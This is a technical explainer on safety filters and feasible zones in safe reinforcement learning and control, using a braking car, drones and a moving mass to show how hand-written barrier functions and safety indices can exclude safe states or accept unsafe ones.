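# Why hand-designed safety constraints give feasible zones that are too small and incomplete, and what it takes to enlarge them safely

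## What a safety filter does and what a feasible zone is

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. The controller, which may be a neural network, a conventional program or a person, chooses the machine's next action. The filter checks that action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and manipulator arms. It also describes filters as an attractive way to use machine-learned controllers, which are often too complex for engineers to verify in advance.

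A filter works only as well as its boundary between safe and unsafe. People usually write that boundary by hand as a formula, and one complaint is that these formulas rule out far too much. Evaluating that complaint requires some terms from control engineering.

### The filter's loop

The state x of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with the controller's choices, determines what happens next. For a car driving straight at an obstacle, the state can be just the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. An action u is a choice the controller can make at a given moment, in this case how hard to brake. The dynamics model f gives the next state x′ from the present state and action, x′ = f(x, u). A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

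Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The learning program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. A separate constraint function h specifies safety by expressing a requirement such as "do not hit the obstacle" as a number. The state x meets the requirement when h(x) ≤ 0 and violates it when h(x) > 0. (Some papers use the opposite sign, which only reverses the inequalities.) A safe policy must keep h(x) ≤ 0 at every future step.

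Trial and error is harmless in a simulator but risky on a real machine, because a policy early in its training may do almost anything. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) reserves the term "safe exploration" for learning in which every intermediate policy, not just the final one, must respect the constraint. It also requires each run to continue until the task is over, so the experiment can't be stopped just before something goes wrong.

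A filter makes this kind of learning possible. At each step, the policy reads the state and proposes an action. The filter checks whether this state-action pair belongs to a set it treats as safe. If it does, the machine carries out the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces the action with one that, in this state, gives a pair in the set. Hobbs and colleagues call the proposed action the desired input and the action carried out the actual input. In their account, the filter must first enforce the constraint and, subject to that, keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one.

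In one example from practice, a human pilot plays the role of the policy. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision filter, which the Air Force had begun to install less than two years earlier, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. It did this without any information about why the aircraft was heading for the ground. Much of the appeal of a safety filter is this independence from the policy, which lets engineers retrain or replace the policy without verifying the filter again. It also means that safety depends entirely on the set against which the filter checks.

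### Why satisfying the constraint now is not enough

Satisfying the constraint now is not enough to put a state in that set, as the example of a braking car shows. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by an overlapping group of researchers, considers a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car's only action is to brake, with a deceleration anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s². The reward at each step is minus the square of the deceleration, so not braking gives the highest reward at any single step. The constraint function is h(x) = −d, where d is the distance to the obstacle. The constrained set, meaning all states that satisfy the constraint now, whatever happens next, is d ≥ 0.

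A car 5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is in the constrained set because it has not hit anything, but it is certain to crash. Even under full braking, it would cover 2.0 m, 1.9 m and 1.8 m in the next three 0.1 s steps, a total of 5.7 m. A filter that checked only whether the next state satisfies the constraint would let the car coast at 5 m, because the next state is 3 m from the obstacle, and again at 3 m. At 1 m, no action would keep the next state within the constraint.

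What matters is the stopping distance. A car that brakes at a constant 10 m/s² from speed v covers v²/20 metres before it stands still, so a safe future exists exactly when

d ≥ v²/20.

The car needs 5 m to stop at 10 m/s and 20 m at 20 m/s. Every state with a distance of up to 20 m and a speed of up to 20 m/s satisfies the constraint, but from a third of these states the car will eventually violate it whatever it does.

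The formula is exact for a car that moves in continuous time. In the tutorial's equations, the car covers each 0.1 s step at its starting speed for that step and only then slows down. Full braking from 20 m/s therefore takes 0.1 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 21 m. A car that starts braking at 20 m/s from the 20 m that the formula allows reaches the obstacle after 1.6 s, still moving at 4 m/s. The one-metre error does no harm in a demonstration, but more generally, a boundary that is exact for one set of dynamics can be slightly too permissive for another that looks almost the same.

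Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) separately defines the states that satisfy every constraint now and the states from which a given policy will keep satisfying them. The second set depends on the policy. A driver who never brakes harder than 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, twice the distance needed at full braking, so this driver's safe set is smaller than the one the car's brakes allow.

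### Feasible regions and feasible zones

The general definitions describe what the machine could do under the best possible control, rather than under a particular policy. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed action keeps the machine in the set. A control invariant set can be unsafe. For example, a car that has already passed through the obstacle stays past it, so the states with d < 0 form a control invariant set even though they violate the constraint. A feasible region is a control invariant set in which every state satisfies the constraint, so a suitable policy can avoid violations forever from any state in it.

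A feasible region can be too small to be useful. For example, the states in which the car is parked short of the obstacle form a feasible region, because a parked car can stay parked, but a filter built on that region would forbid driving. The largest feasible region is the union of all feasible regions, called the maximum feasible region. The union is itself feasible because each state in it still has the action that kept it inside its original region. Yang and colleagues prove in their tutorial that a state belongs to the maximum feasible region exactly when some policy satisfies the constraint at every future step from there. For the car in continuous time, this region is d ≥ v²/20. Hobbs and colleagues use an older name for it, the viability kernel.

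A safety filter checks actions, so it needs more than a region of safe states to decide what to allow. In the earlier example of the car at 20 m/s, with the tutorial's 0.1 s steps, the only safe action at 21 m from the obstacle is to brake at the full 10 m/s². At 22 m, any deceleration of at least 5 m/s² is safe. At 23 m, any action is safe for one more step, including coasting. All three states are in the maximum feasible region, so a list of safe states does not distinguish between them, even though the policy has no choice of action at 21 m and a free choice at 23 m.

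For this reason Yang and colleagues work with a feasible zone, which is a set Z of state-action pairs (x, u) with two properties:

- every state that appears in Z satisfies h(x) ≤ 0;
- for every pair (x, u) in Z, the next state f(x, u) also appears in Z, paired with at least one action.

The second property prevents dead ends. Every state-action pair in the zone leads to a state that has at least one action in the zone. When the dynamics are uncertain, the model gives a set of possible next states, and all of them have to appear in Z. The maximum feasible zone is again the union of all feasible zones. In experiments with a simple moving mass, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern as with the braking car, where every action is feasible in the middle of the zone but only particular ones are feasible towards the edge.

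A method's recall is the size of the zone it finds divided by the size of the maximum feasible zone under the true dynamics. Suppose a designer uses the driving-school rule of keeping at least two seconds from the obstacle, d ≥ 2v. The rule is sound for speeds up to 20 m/s, because a car that obeys it can always brake hard enough to keep obeying it. But it requires 40 m at 20 m/s, where about 20 m would be enough, and 10 m at 5 m/s, where less than 2 m would be enough. Over states with distances up to 40 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, the rule's recall is about 60 per cent.

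Computing recall requires the true dynamics, so people can compute it for test problems but rarely for the machines they build filters for. Recall also reflects only the states a rule wrongly excludes. A hand-written rule can wrongly accept states that have no safe future, and high recall doesn't rule this out.

### How filters represent the safe set

Existing filters differ in how they describe their safe set and in what they do at its edge. Reachability methods compute the maximum feasible region in advance by working backwards from the states that violate the constraint. Control barrier function methods use a function of the state, B(x), which is often written by hand, and keep the machine inside the region B(x) ≤ 0 by limiting how fast B may rise. Safety index methods work in much the same way, with a function that a designer builds from the constraint and its time derivatives.

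Predictive safety filters need only a small set that is already known to be safe, so they don't require a description of a large one. At each step, the filter plans a short backup route from the proposed action into that small set, and it passes the action unchanged whenever a route exists (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). Shielding, which comes from reinforcement learning, overrides the learned policy whenever it would lead to unsafe behaviour. One version simulates a single fixed backup policy to check whether the system could still reach safety.

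Hobbs and colleagues classify filters partly by how they intervene. A Simplex architecture hands control to a separate backup controller. An active set invariance filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the proposed one. For example, if the policy proposes to coast when the car is at 22 m and 20 m/s, a Simplex filter whose backup is an emergency stop brakes at 10 m/s², while an optimising filter that uses the maximum feasible zone brakes at 5 m/s² and leaves the rest to the policy.

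### The argument that hand-designed zones are too small

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues wrote that most existing safety filters define the feasible zone with human-designed constraints, such as linear limits on a robot's distance and speed relative to nearby objects, barrier functions, and safety indices. They argue that these constraints are "usually too restrictive" because they have to guarantee safety. The resulting zone is unreasonably small and the policy overly conservative. A learning system can gather data and reward only inside its zone, so a small zone limits both what the policy can do and what it can find out. Yang and colleagues propose letting the machine learn its own dynamics from inside the zone and widening the zone as the model improves.

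The argument contains three claims, and they can be true or false separately.

One problem with hand-designed constraints is that they can exclude safe states. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, breaks the two-second rule but can still stop with room to spare.

The filter also refuses safe actions, even in states that the rule accepts. At 20 m/s and exactly 40 m, the car is within the two-second rule, but only braking at the full 10 m/s² keeps it there, even though it could safely coast for another 17 m. This loss is separate because a filter could accept every state in the maximum feasible region and still refuse many of the safe actions there. Its recall over states would then be 100 per cent, but it would still repeatedly overrule the policy with no gain in safety.

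The remaining claim is that more information would recover the safe states that the rule excludes. It is the most important of the three and needs the most care.

The February paper does not test its claim that human-designed constraints are usually too restrictive. The claim appears in the introduction as a description of earlier work. The experiments compare the method that Yang and colleagues propose with the true maximum feasible zone, and include no hand-designed filter. Independent work does support the direction of the claim. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safe sets written out explicitly may be much smaller than the largest one obtainable, and Schoellig and colleagues note that a barrier function generally captures only part of that largest set. But neither group attributes this to human caution alone. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the mathematical methods for identifying such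 sets scale badly to complex machines with many state variables, so the resulting sets are smaller than they need to be.

Whether enlarging the feasible zone takes new information depends on why it is too small. The designer of the two-second rule already knew how hard the car can brake, so recovering the lost states takes a line of algebra and no new data. If the designer instead knew only that the brakes deliver somewhere between 5 and 10 m/s², a rule that has to be safe in every case would have to assume 5. The stopping distance would then be v²/10, which at 20 m/s is 40 m again. The same margin can therefore come from a crude formula, which a better calculation would fix, or from uncertainty about the brakes, which only measuring them could reduce.

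## How hand-written barrier rules exclude safe states and safe actions

When the dynamics are known exactly, a hand-written rule excludes safe states and actions only because of its formula. The braking car is a good test for such formulas because its maximum feasible region, d ≥ v²/20, is simple enough to compare with other rules by hand.

### What designers write

The simplest kind of rule limits a measured quantity one step ahead. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, start from quantities such as the temperature in a data centre or a robot's distance from a wall, which they call safety signals. The designer picks the signals and sets a limit C for each. A small neural network then learns from logged data how strongly the action moves each signal. If c(x) is the signal's present value and g(x) is the network's output, the filter predicts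 the next value as

c(x′) ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u.

This is a straight line in the action, so one formula gives the nearest acceptable action. When the proposed action u would take the signal past its limit, the filter subtracts just enough of g(x) to bring the prediction back to C:

u_safe = u − λ g(x), where λ = max{0, (c(x) + g(x)·u − C) / (g(x)·g(x))}.

The program learns g, but the designer still chooses the limits. In one simulated task, Dalal and colleagues required a ball to stay inside a cube with sides of length 1. They set the filter's limits at 0.1 and 0.9 along each axis, instead of 0 and 1, to leave room for corrections. The inner cube has only 51 per cent of the volume of the full one. The ball's targets always appeared between 0.2 and 0.8, so excluding the outer half probably did little harm in that task. For a simulated spaceship, they left a gap of 0.05 at each wall of a corridor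 1 unit wide.

The filter prevented every violation in ten training runs on each of four tasks. But a fixed gap doesn't change with speed. A car at 20 m/s needs a gap of about 20 m, and the same gap would also hold back a car at walking pace that could stop in about 10 cm.

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, make the limit depend on speed. Their filter, for a robot arm with six joints, solves a quadratic program, which means that it looks for the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. One type of inequality limits how fast a part of the arm may approach an obstacle at distance d:

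closing speed ≤ ξ (d − d_m) / (d_M − d_m).

The limit on closing speed applies only within the influence distance d_M. It is ξ at d_M and falls to zero at the security distance d_m. If the arm is any closer than d_m, it has to back away. The designer chooses ξ, d_M and d_m, but the boundary is a straight line on a plot of closing speed against distance for any choice of these constants.

The arm had 20 collision constraints of this type, plus 36 limits on the position, speed and torque of its joints. Pham and colleagues also built a convex hull by hand around each link of the arm, to make distances quick to compute. A convex hull has no dents, so the filter treats any hollow in the real link as solid.

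*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to the whole state. Its barrier is B(x) = −(p·x + q). The designer chooses the weights p, the offset q and a rate that limits how fast the state may approach the boundary. Each barrier has a flat boundary, so several together enclose a polytope, a region with flat faces. One experiment required a pendulum's angle to stay between −1 and 1 radian, and another required a gap of 2 m between cars.

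A polytope is always convex, which is a serious restriction near obstacles. The free space around a post is not convex, so a polytope can cover the space on one side of the post but not all the way round. Polytopes work much better for the braking car. A single face gives the two-second rule, d ≥ 2v, which has a recall of about 60 per cent. Two faces, d ≥ v and d ≥ 2v − 10, reduce the distance needed at 20 m/s from 40 m to 30 m and raise the recall to about 82 per cent, and the brakes can still keep the car inside the polytope.

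Curved boundaries are possible with a safety index, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka proposed in 2014. Both are also authors of the tutorial by Yang and colleagues, which gives the general form as the constraint function plus weighted time derivatives of it:

φ = h + k₁ḣ + k₂ḧ + …

The designer chooses the weights and can also replace the first term with another function that is zero in the same places, which bends the boundary. For the braking car, Yang and colleagues use

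φ = σ − dⁿ + k v,

with a small fixed margin σ = 0.12. The boundary is a straight line for n = 1 and a parabola for n = 2. For n = 0.5 the permitted speed grows with the square root of the distance, as it does on the true boundary.

### Why the region inside a barrier is safe

A control barrier function in discrete time has to meet two conditions. If a state violates the constraint, so that h(x) > 0, then B(x) > 0. And from every state, some allowed action leads to a next state x′ with

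B(x′) − B(x) ≤ −α(B(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with |α(z)| ≤ |z|. Designers often take α to be multiplication by a constant between 0 and 1, and write the constant as α too. The inequality, known as the rate condition, then becomes

B(x′) ≤ (1 − α) B(x).

Inside the region, −B(x) is positive and serves as a safety margin. The rate condition lets this margin shrink by at most the fraction α in one step.

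To see that the region is invariant, suppose B(x) ≤ 0. Since |α(B(x))| ≤ |B(x)|, we have α(B(x)) ≥ B(x), and so B(x) − α(B(x)) ≤ 0. Under the rate condition, B(x′) is no larger than this difference, so B(x′) ≤ 0 and the next state is also in the region. Some action meets the rate condition there too, so the argument repeats at every later step. All of these states satisfy h ≤ 0, because a state with h > 0 would have B > 0.

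The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form a feasible region. It lies inside the maximum feasible region and is generally smaller. The barrier function guarantees that the states inside its region are safe, but states outside it may be just as safe.

A safety index needs a looser condition,

φ(x′) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

Inside the region, the index may rise by any amount that keeps it at or below zero. Outside the region, it has to fall by at least η per step until it reaches zero.

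The hard part in practice is showing that a suitable action exists at every state. Yang and colleagues chose α = 0.1 for their car by trial and error and did not verify that such an action always exists. Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer supplies a valid safe set, but acknowledge that computing one is difficult. If that assumption is wrong, a rule may allow states from which the system cannot stay safe.

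### Safe states outside the region

For the braking car, Yang and colleagues use the barrier

B(x) = −d + k v².

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so a barrier that requires a distance of kv² assumes a braking rate of 1/(2k). With k = 0.5, the assumed rate is 1 m/s², a tenth of what the brakes can do. The barrier then requires 200 m at 20 m/s. At 20 m from the obstacle, it allows only 6.3 m/s, although the car could stop in that distance from 20 m/s. With k = 0.05, the assumed rate is the full 10 m/s², and the barrier recovers the maximum feasible region, apart from a small error caused by the simulation's 0.1 s steps.

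Yang and colleagues varied k in simulation with a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by optimisation and carries out only the first step. The region grew as k fell, and at k = 0.05 it matched the maximum. Whenever the controller could satisfy the barrier's conditions at the start of a run, it could keep satisfying them, as the invariance proof implies. A car began to brake at once with k = 0.5, but with k = 0.05 it held its speed for a while first.

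They also varied the safety index. For that they quote a design rule from earlier work, which guarantees that the brakes can hold the car inside the region at any speed up to v_max. With maximum braking a_max, it reads

n (σ + k v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ a_max / v_max.

At a top speed of 20 m/s, the rule requires k to be at least 320 for n = 2, at least 2 for n = 1 and at least 0.22 for n = 0.5. The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the car in continuous time. Recall is calculated over states with distances up to 40 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, as it was for the two-second rule.

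| Rule | Distance required at 20 m/s | Speed allowed at 20 m | Recall over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, k = 0.5 | 200 m | 6.3 m/s | 36% |
| Barrier, k = 0.2 | 80 m | 10 m/s | 57% |
| Barrier, k = 0.1 | 40 m | 14.1 m/s | 80% |
| Barrier, k = 0.05 | 20 m | 20 m/s | 100% |
| Safety index, n = 2, k = 320 | 80 m | 1.2 m/s | 10% |
| Safety index, n = 1, k = 2 | 40 m | 9.9 m/s | 60% |
| Safety index, n = 0.5, k = 0.23 | 22 m | 18.9 m/s | 97% |

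The barrier with k = 0.2 and the index with n = 2 both require 80 m at 20 m/s, but one keeps 57 per cent of the safe states and the other 10 per cent. The difference comes from how hard the car has to brake to follow each boundary. On the true boundary it brakes at 10 m/s² until it stops. On the straight line d = 2v it needs 10 m/s² at 20 m/s but only 1 m/s² at 2 m/s, so at low speed the rule leaves nine tenths of the braking power unused. The parabola is worse, allowing only 5 m/s at 40 m, where following it takes just 1.25 m/s² of braking.

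Tuning k can't do much to correct a bad shape. The values of k in the table for n = 2 and n = 1 are already the smallest that the design rule permits. When Yang and colleagues broke the rule by trying n = 2 with k = 5, it was no longer possible to stay safe from some of the accepted states.

In their second experiment, a vehicle that could steer as well as brake moved past a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The barrier was B = 0.7 − d − k ḋ, where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre and ḋ is its rate of change. The constant alone adds 0.2 m to the radius. In some runs, the vehicle started from a state that the barrier rejected and still passed the obstacle safely. The region that the barrier accepted was also smaller than the one the researchers found by checking the constraint over a long horizon.

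These results show that hand-written formulas can exclude many safe states and actions, but a suitable one, such as the formula with k = 0.05 that a person derived from school physics, can exclude almost none. Yang and colleagues chose their other parameters for demonstration, so the experiments do not show how much the rules in working machines usually exclude.

### Safe actions that the rate condition refuses

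Even with exactly the right region, the rate condition can refuse safe actions. Take the barrier with k = 0.05 and α = 0.1, and a car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Here B = −30 + 20 = −10, so the rate condition requires B(x′) ≤ −9. In the next 0.1 s the car covers 2 m, which leaves 28 m, and its new speed v′ has to satisfy

−28 + 0.05 v′² ≤ −9.

That gives v′ ≤ 19.49 m/s, so the car has to brake at about 5.1 m/s² or harder. But if it did not brake at all, B would be −28 + 20 = −8, still well inside the region. The car could coast for four steps, down to 22 m, and still stop in time. Every deceleration between 0 and 10 m/s² is safe here, but the rate condition rules out about half of them.

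| Distance at 20 m/s | Least braking under the rate condition | Least braking that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 35 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5.1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 25 m | 7.6 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 22 m | 9.2 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |

A coasting car uses 0.1v metres of its margin in each step, and the rate condition lets it use a tenth of the margin. It may therefore coast only while the margin is at least v metres, the distance it covers in one second. At 20 m/s this adds 20 m to the stopping distance, so the filter starts to intervene at 40 m, as the two-second rule would. With α = 0.5 it would start at 24 m. Keeping α at 0.1 but shortening the steps to 0.01 s would reduce the extra distance from 20 m to 2 m.

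For distances up to 40 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, with all decelerations weighted equally, the rate condition with α = 0.1 keeps practically all of the safe states but about 87 per cent of the safe state-action pairs. The pairs it excludes all lie within one second's travel of the boundary, where a policy that prefers to brake late would spend much of its time.

Yang and colleagues saw this loss when they also ran the car under a constraint based on the reachability value function, which gives the worst constraint value that the safest policy will ever meet. For this car, the function is the same as the barrier with k = 0.05, but this constraint only requires the next state to stay in the region. Under both this constraint and the safety index with η = 0, the cars drove less conservatively than under the barrier. They did not slow down until they reached the boundary, whereas under the barrier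 they braked well before it.

A designer could remove this loss by setting α = 1, which reduces the rate condition to B(x′) ≤ 0. A smaller α makes the car approach the boundary gradually and leaves a margin in case the model is slightly wrong. The designer should count this as a deliberate margin, separate from the one already in the region.

### Overrides that make things worse

An unsuitable barrier can do more harm to two aircraft than slowing them down. In *Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers*, Squires, Konda and colleagues (2021) study fixed-wing drones that must keep a minimum distance apart, and build each barrier from an evasive manoeuvre chosen in advance. B(x) is the worst constraint value that would occur if both aircraft started the manoeuvre now, so a state is inside the region exactly when the manoeuvre would keep them far enough apart. Inside the region,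 the rate condition always has a solution because an aircraft can start the manoeuvre. B(x) can't get worse during the manoeuvre, since the rest of a flight can't contain a worse moment than the whole flight. The car's barrier works the same way, with steady braking at 1/(2k) as the manoeuvre.

One of the manoeuvres Squires and colleagues use is flying straight. If two aircraft at the same altitude are heading directly towards each other, flying straight ends in a collision, so the barrier classes the state as unsafe even when they are hundreds of kilometres apart and have ample time to turn. Squires and colleagues note that someone could exploit this by pointing a distant aircraft at another to force it off its route.

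In their other manoeuvre, both aircraft turn at the same rate, which solves the head-on case but can make the filter intervene when the aircraft would have passed safely. Suppose they are about to pass each other on the left, with more than the required separation but less than four turn radii between their paths. If both turned, their circles could bring them together, so the filter intervenes before they pass. It makes each aircraft cross over and pass on the other's right, barely farther away than the minimum separation. Without the filter, they would have flown straight past each other many times that distance apart. In the researchers' later simulations, with a speed of 15 m/s and a turn rate of 12 degrees per second, four turn radii come to nearly 290 m, while only an approach within 25 m counts as a collision.

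Enlarging the region does not always reduce such interventions. Squires and colleagues give the example of a mass 2 m from a wall, moving towards it at 1 m/s. They improve the evasive manoeuvre at this state, which can't make the region smaller. Yet by their calculation, the maximum allowed acceleration towards the wall falls from 3.77 to 3.67 m/s². (The equations as printed give a fall from 3.19 to 3.15 m/s².) The better manoeuvre gives the state a larger margin, and the rate condition requires the next state to keep a fixed share of it.

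The effect is small here but clearer with the braking car. At 8 m and 10 m/s, with α = 0.1, the barrier with k = 0.05 requires braking at 7.3 m/s². The barrier with k = 0.08 requires only 6.5 m/s², even though its region is smaller (recall is about 88 per cent) and this state lies on its boundary. With k = 0.05, the car has a margin of 3 m and may use 0.3 m of it, but it travels 1 m in the step, so braking has to make up the other 0.7 m. With k = 0.08, the car has no margin and braking has to make up the full 1 m, but each reduction in v² makes up 1.6 times as much distance. Neither amount of braking is necessary yet, since the car could coast for another step and still stop.

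Squires and colleagues propose combining two barriers by using the larger margin at each state, so the combined region contains every state in either region. The combined barrier can still forbid an action that one of the barriers allows, although they state otherwise. At the braking car's state, the larger margin is 3 m, from k = 0.05, so the combined barrier still requires 7.3 m/s². A filter can allow both sets of actions by checking each barrier separately. If the state is inside a barrier's region and the action meets that barrier's rate condition, the next state is also inside that region, regardless of the other barrier's value.

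### Why designers accept loose rules

Some of this looseness comes from the machine's mechanics. Braking changes a car's speed first and its distance only afterwards. In the tutorial's equations, the next distance is d − 0.1v whatever the brakes do, so a barrier made from distance alone has the same next value whether the car brakes fully or coasts. Control engineers say such a constraint has a high relative degree, meaning they have to differentiate it more than once before the action appears. The designer has to add a term for speed, but the physical requirement "do not hit the obstacle" doesn't determine which term to use. The two-second rule and the exact stopping distance are both possible choices.

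Limits on the action make the choice harder. Liu and Tomizuka's original guarantee for the safety index assumes that actions have no limits. With limits, the designer has to show that a strong enough action exists at every point of the boundary, and it is easier to write one inequality for the worst case. The design rule for the car uses the top speed as the worst case. For n = 1, it gives a two-second rule if the car can reach 20 m/s and a four-second rule if it can reach 40 m/s. The faster car has to keep four seconds from the obstacle even when it is driving at 5 m/s.

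When there are several obstacles, rules that are each sound can still fail together, because the action that avoids one obstacle can lead towards another. Dalal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that at most one constraint affects the action at a time, which is reasonable for an object in open space, where one wall is usually the closest. For systems in which constraints overlap, they suggest treating the smallest of several distances as a single signal, and they leave cases with more than a few signals to later work.

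Designers also need rules that a computer can apply within a fraction of a second. The limits in a quadratic program must be linear in the action. If the next state is linear in the action, a linear barrier gives such a limit, but a barrier containing v² gives a quadratic one. Pham and colleagues' filter added only about 4 milliseconds to each step. Squires and colleagues took their two manoeuvres, flying straight on and turning at a constant rate, from earlier work in which they were chosen for a similar reason. A formula gives the smallest future separation between the aircraft directly for these manoeuvres, while a manoeuvre that responds to the other aircraft would require simulating the flight at every step.

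Squires and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network trained on simulated flights to predict the closest approach. This gave a much larger region but lost the safety guarantee. In their tests, 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of runs starting from states the network classified as safe ended in a collision, compared with about 9 per cent when no filter intervened.

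## When a hand-written rule is too weak: states accepted with no safe future

The neural network that Squires and colleagues trained accepted a few states that ended in collisions. A hand-written formula can do the same, even if it accounts for speed or future motion.

### A rule that can be met now but not later

In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues distinguish two properties of a state under a given rule. A state is initially feasible if some policy can meet the rule from there for as many steps ahead as the rule covers. It is endlessly feasible if, in addition, the rule can still be met at every later step, whichever permitted actions the policy takes. The second definition must cover every permitted action because a filter lets the policy choose among them, and a policy optimized for reward may choose the worst one.

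Suppose the rule for the braking car is that it must not pass the obstacle within the next two steps:

h(x_i) ≤ 0 for i = 0, 1, 2.

Suppose a car is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. In the tutorial's equations, it covers 2 m in the first step regardless of braking. Full braking reduces its speed to 19 m/s, so it covers 1.9 m in the second step and has 6.1 m left. The rule therefore accepts the state. It also allows the car to coast, which would leave 6 m. But stopping from 20 m/s takes 21 m, so the car hits the obstacle at 15 m/s even if it brakes fully from the start.

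The rule can also lead to a crash from a safe state. Suppose a car is 30 m away at 20 m/s, with room to stop, but its policy coasts whenever the rule allows it. The car coasts to 22 m, where it could still stop, and then to 20 m, where it no longer can. Coasting still meets the rule at every step down to 4 m, and it does so even at 4 m because two more steps would bring the car exactly to the obstacle. At 2 m no action meets the rule, so the filter can only brake as hard as possible, and the car reaches the obstacle at 19 m/s.

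This two-step rule accepts every safe state, so its recall is 100 per cent. But for distances up to 20 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, more than a quarter of the states it accepts have no safe future.

### What happens when a rule is weakened

Yang and colleagues call one rule weaker than another if every policy that meets the stricter rule also meets the weaker one. Their standard of comparison is the real constraint, which for the car means never passing the obstacle at any future step. Suppose rule 1 is weaker than rule 2, and rule 2 is weaker than the real constraint. If I is the set of initially feasible states under a rule and E the set of endlessly feasible ones, their theorem states that

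E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ maximum feasible region ⊆ I₂ ⊆ I₁.

Weakening a rule thus enlarges the set of states it accepts and shrinks the set from which it keeps the machine safe. (Either set may also stay the same.)

The right-hand half of the chain holds because a policy that meets rule 2 also meets rule 1. Rule 1 therefore accepts every state that rule 2 accepts.

For the left-hand half, take a state in E₁. No action allowed by rule 1 can lead from there to a dead end. Rule 2 allows only some of those actions, so following it can't lead to a dead end either. Rule 2 can also be satisfied at every state along the way, because these states all lie in the maximum feasible region and rule 2 is weaker than the real constraint. The state is therefore also in E₂.

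Yang and colleagues tested this by giving a model predictive controller rules that covered from n = 2 to n = 10 steps ahead and running the car from every state on a grid. With a short horizon, the car crashed from some states inside the maximum feasible region. As the horizon grew, the accepted region shrank and the region from which the controller stayed safe grew. At n = 10, both nearly matched the maximum feasible region. The vehicle that steered past a round obstacle showed the same trend.

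The near match at n = 10 depends on speed. Ten steps last one second, and full braking takes 10 m/s off the car's speed in that time, so the rule covers a complete stop only from 10 m/s or less. The tutorial's equations give these distances:

| Steps checked | Shortest distance accepted at 10 m/s | Shortest distance accepted at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 m | 3.9 m |
| 5 | 4.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 10 | 5.5 m | 15.5 m |
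| 20 | 5.5 m | 21.0 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 5.5 m | 21.0 m |

At 20 m/s, the ten-step rule accepts a car at 16 m, which is 5 m too close. A designer who tested the rule only up to 10 m/s would find almost nothing wrong with it.

A rule that seems well designed can also fail because the policy is poor. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning under the ten-step rule. After 10 training iterations, the network met the rule at many states from which it later crashed. After 10,000 iterations, its two regions were close to those of the model predictive controller. More training corrects the policy's mistakes but not a rule that covers too few steps.

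Making rules stricter is not always a cure. Yang and colleagues warn that the ordering of the endlessly feasible regions need not hold among rules that are already stricter than the real constraint. They explain why but give no example, so consider the car again. Suppose that under rule A, the car must never pass the obstacle and must stay at least 5 m from it for the next two steps. Under rule B, which is stricter, the car must stay at least 5 m away forever.

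From 30 m at 20 m/s, a car can follow rule B indefinitely, because it needs 21 m to stop and has 25 m before it reaches the 5 m mark. Rule A allows the same car to coast to 22 m before it brakes, in which case it stops about 1 m from the obstacle and breaks the 5 m requirement. For part of that journey, the filter has no action that meets rule A. The starting state is therefore endlessly feasible under the stricter rule B but not under rule A. However, a stricter rule can also lose endlessly feasible states, as the car's barrier did when k rose from 0.05 to 0.5.

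### When the action has no effect on the barrier

A filter can also fail when every state in its region has a safe future, if its check on actions is too weak. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions*, study how this happens with control barrier functions in continuous time. There the filter limits the barrier's rate of change, which has one part due to the machine's present motion and another due to the action:

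Ḃ = a(x) + b(x)·u ≤ −γ(B),

where γ is an increasing function that plays the part of α. The condition restricts u only through b(x). Where b(x) is zero, it places no limit on the action at all, and the filter passes anything the motors can deliver. Brunke and colleagues call such a filter inactive.

Their simulation uses a mass on a line with position p and velocity v. The action u is its acceleration, between −2 and 2. In the sign convention used here, the barrier is

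B = p² + 2v² − 1,

so the region is an ellipse. Its rate of change is Ḃ = 2pv + 4vu, and the part due to the action vanishes whenever the mass is at rest.

When the mass is at rest at p = −1, on the edge of the ellipse, both terms of Ḃ are zero, so the condition holds for every acceleration, including −2, directly outwards. A filter that reacted instantly would correct the push as soon as the mass moved, but a computer holds each action for a whole time step, and by the next check the mass is outside. By the formula Brunke and colleagues derive, only accelerations between 0 and about 0.5 keep the mass inside, an eighth of the range the filter permits.

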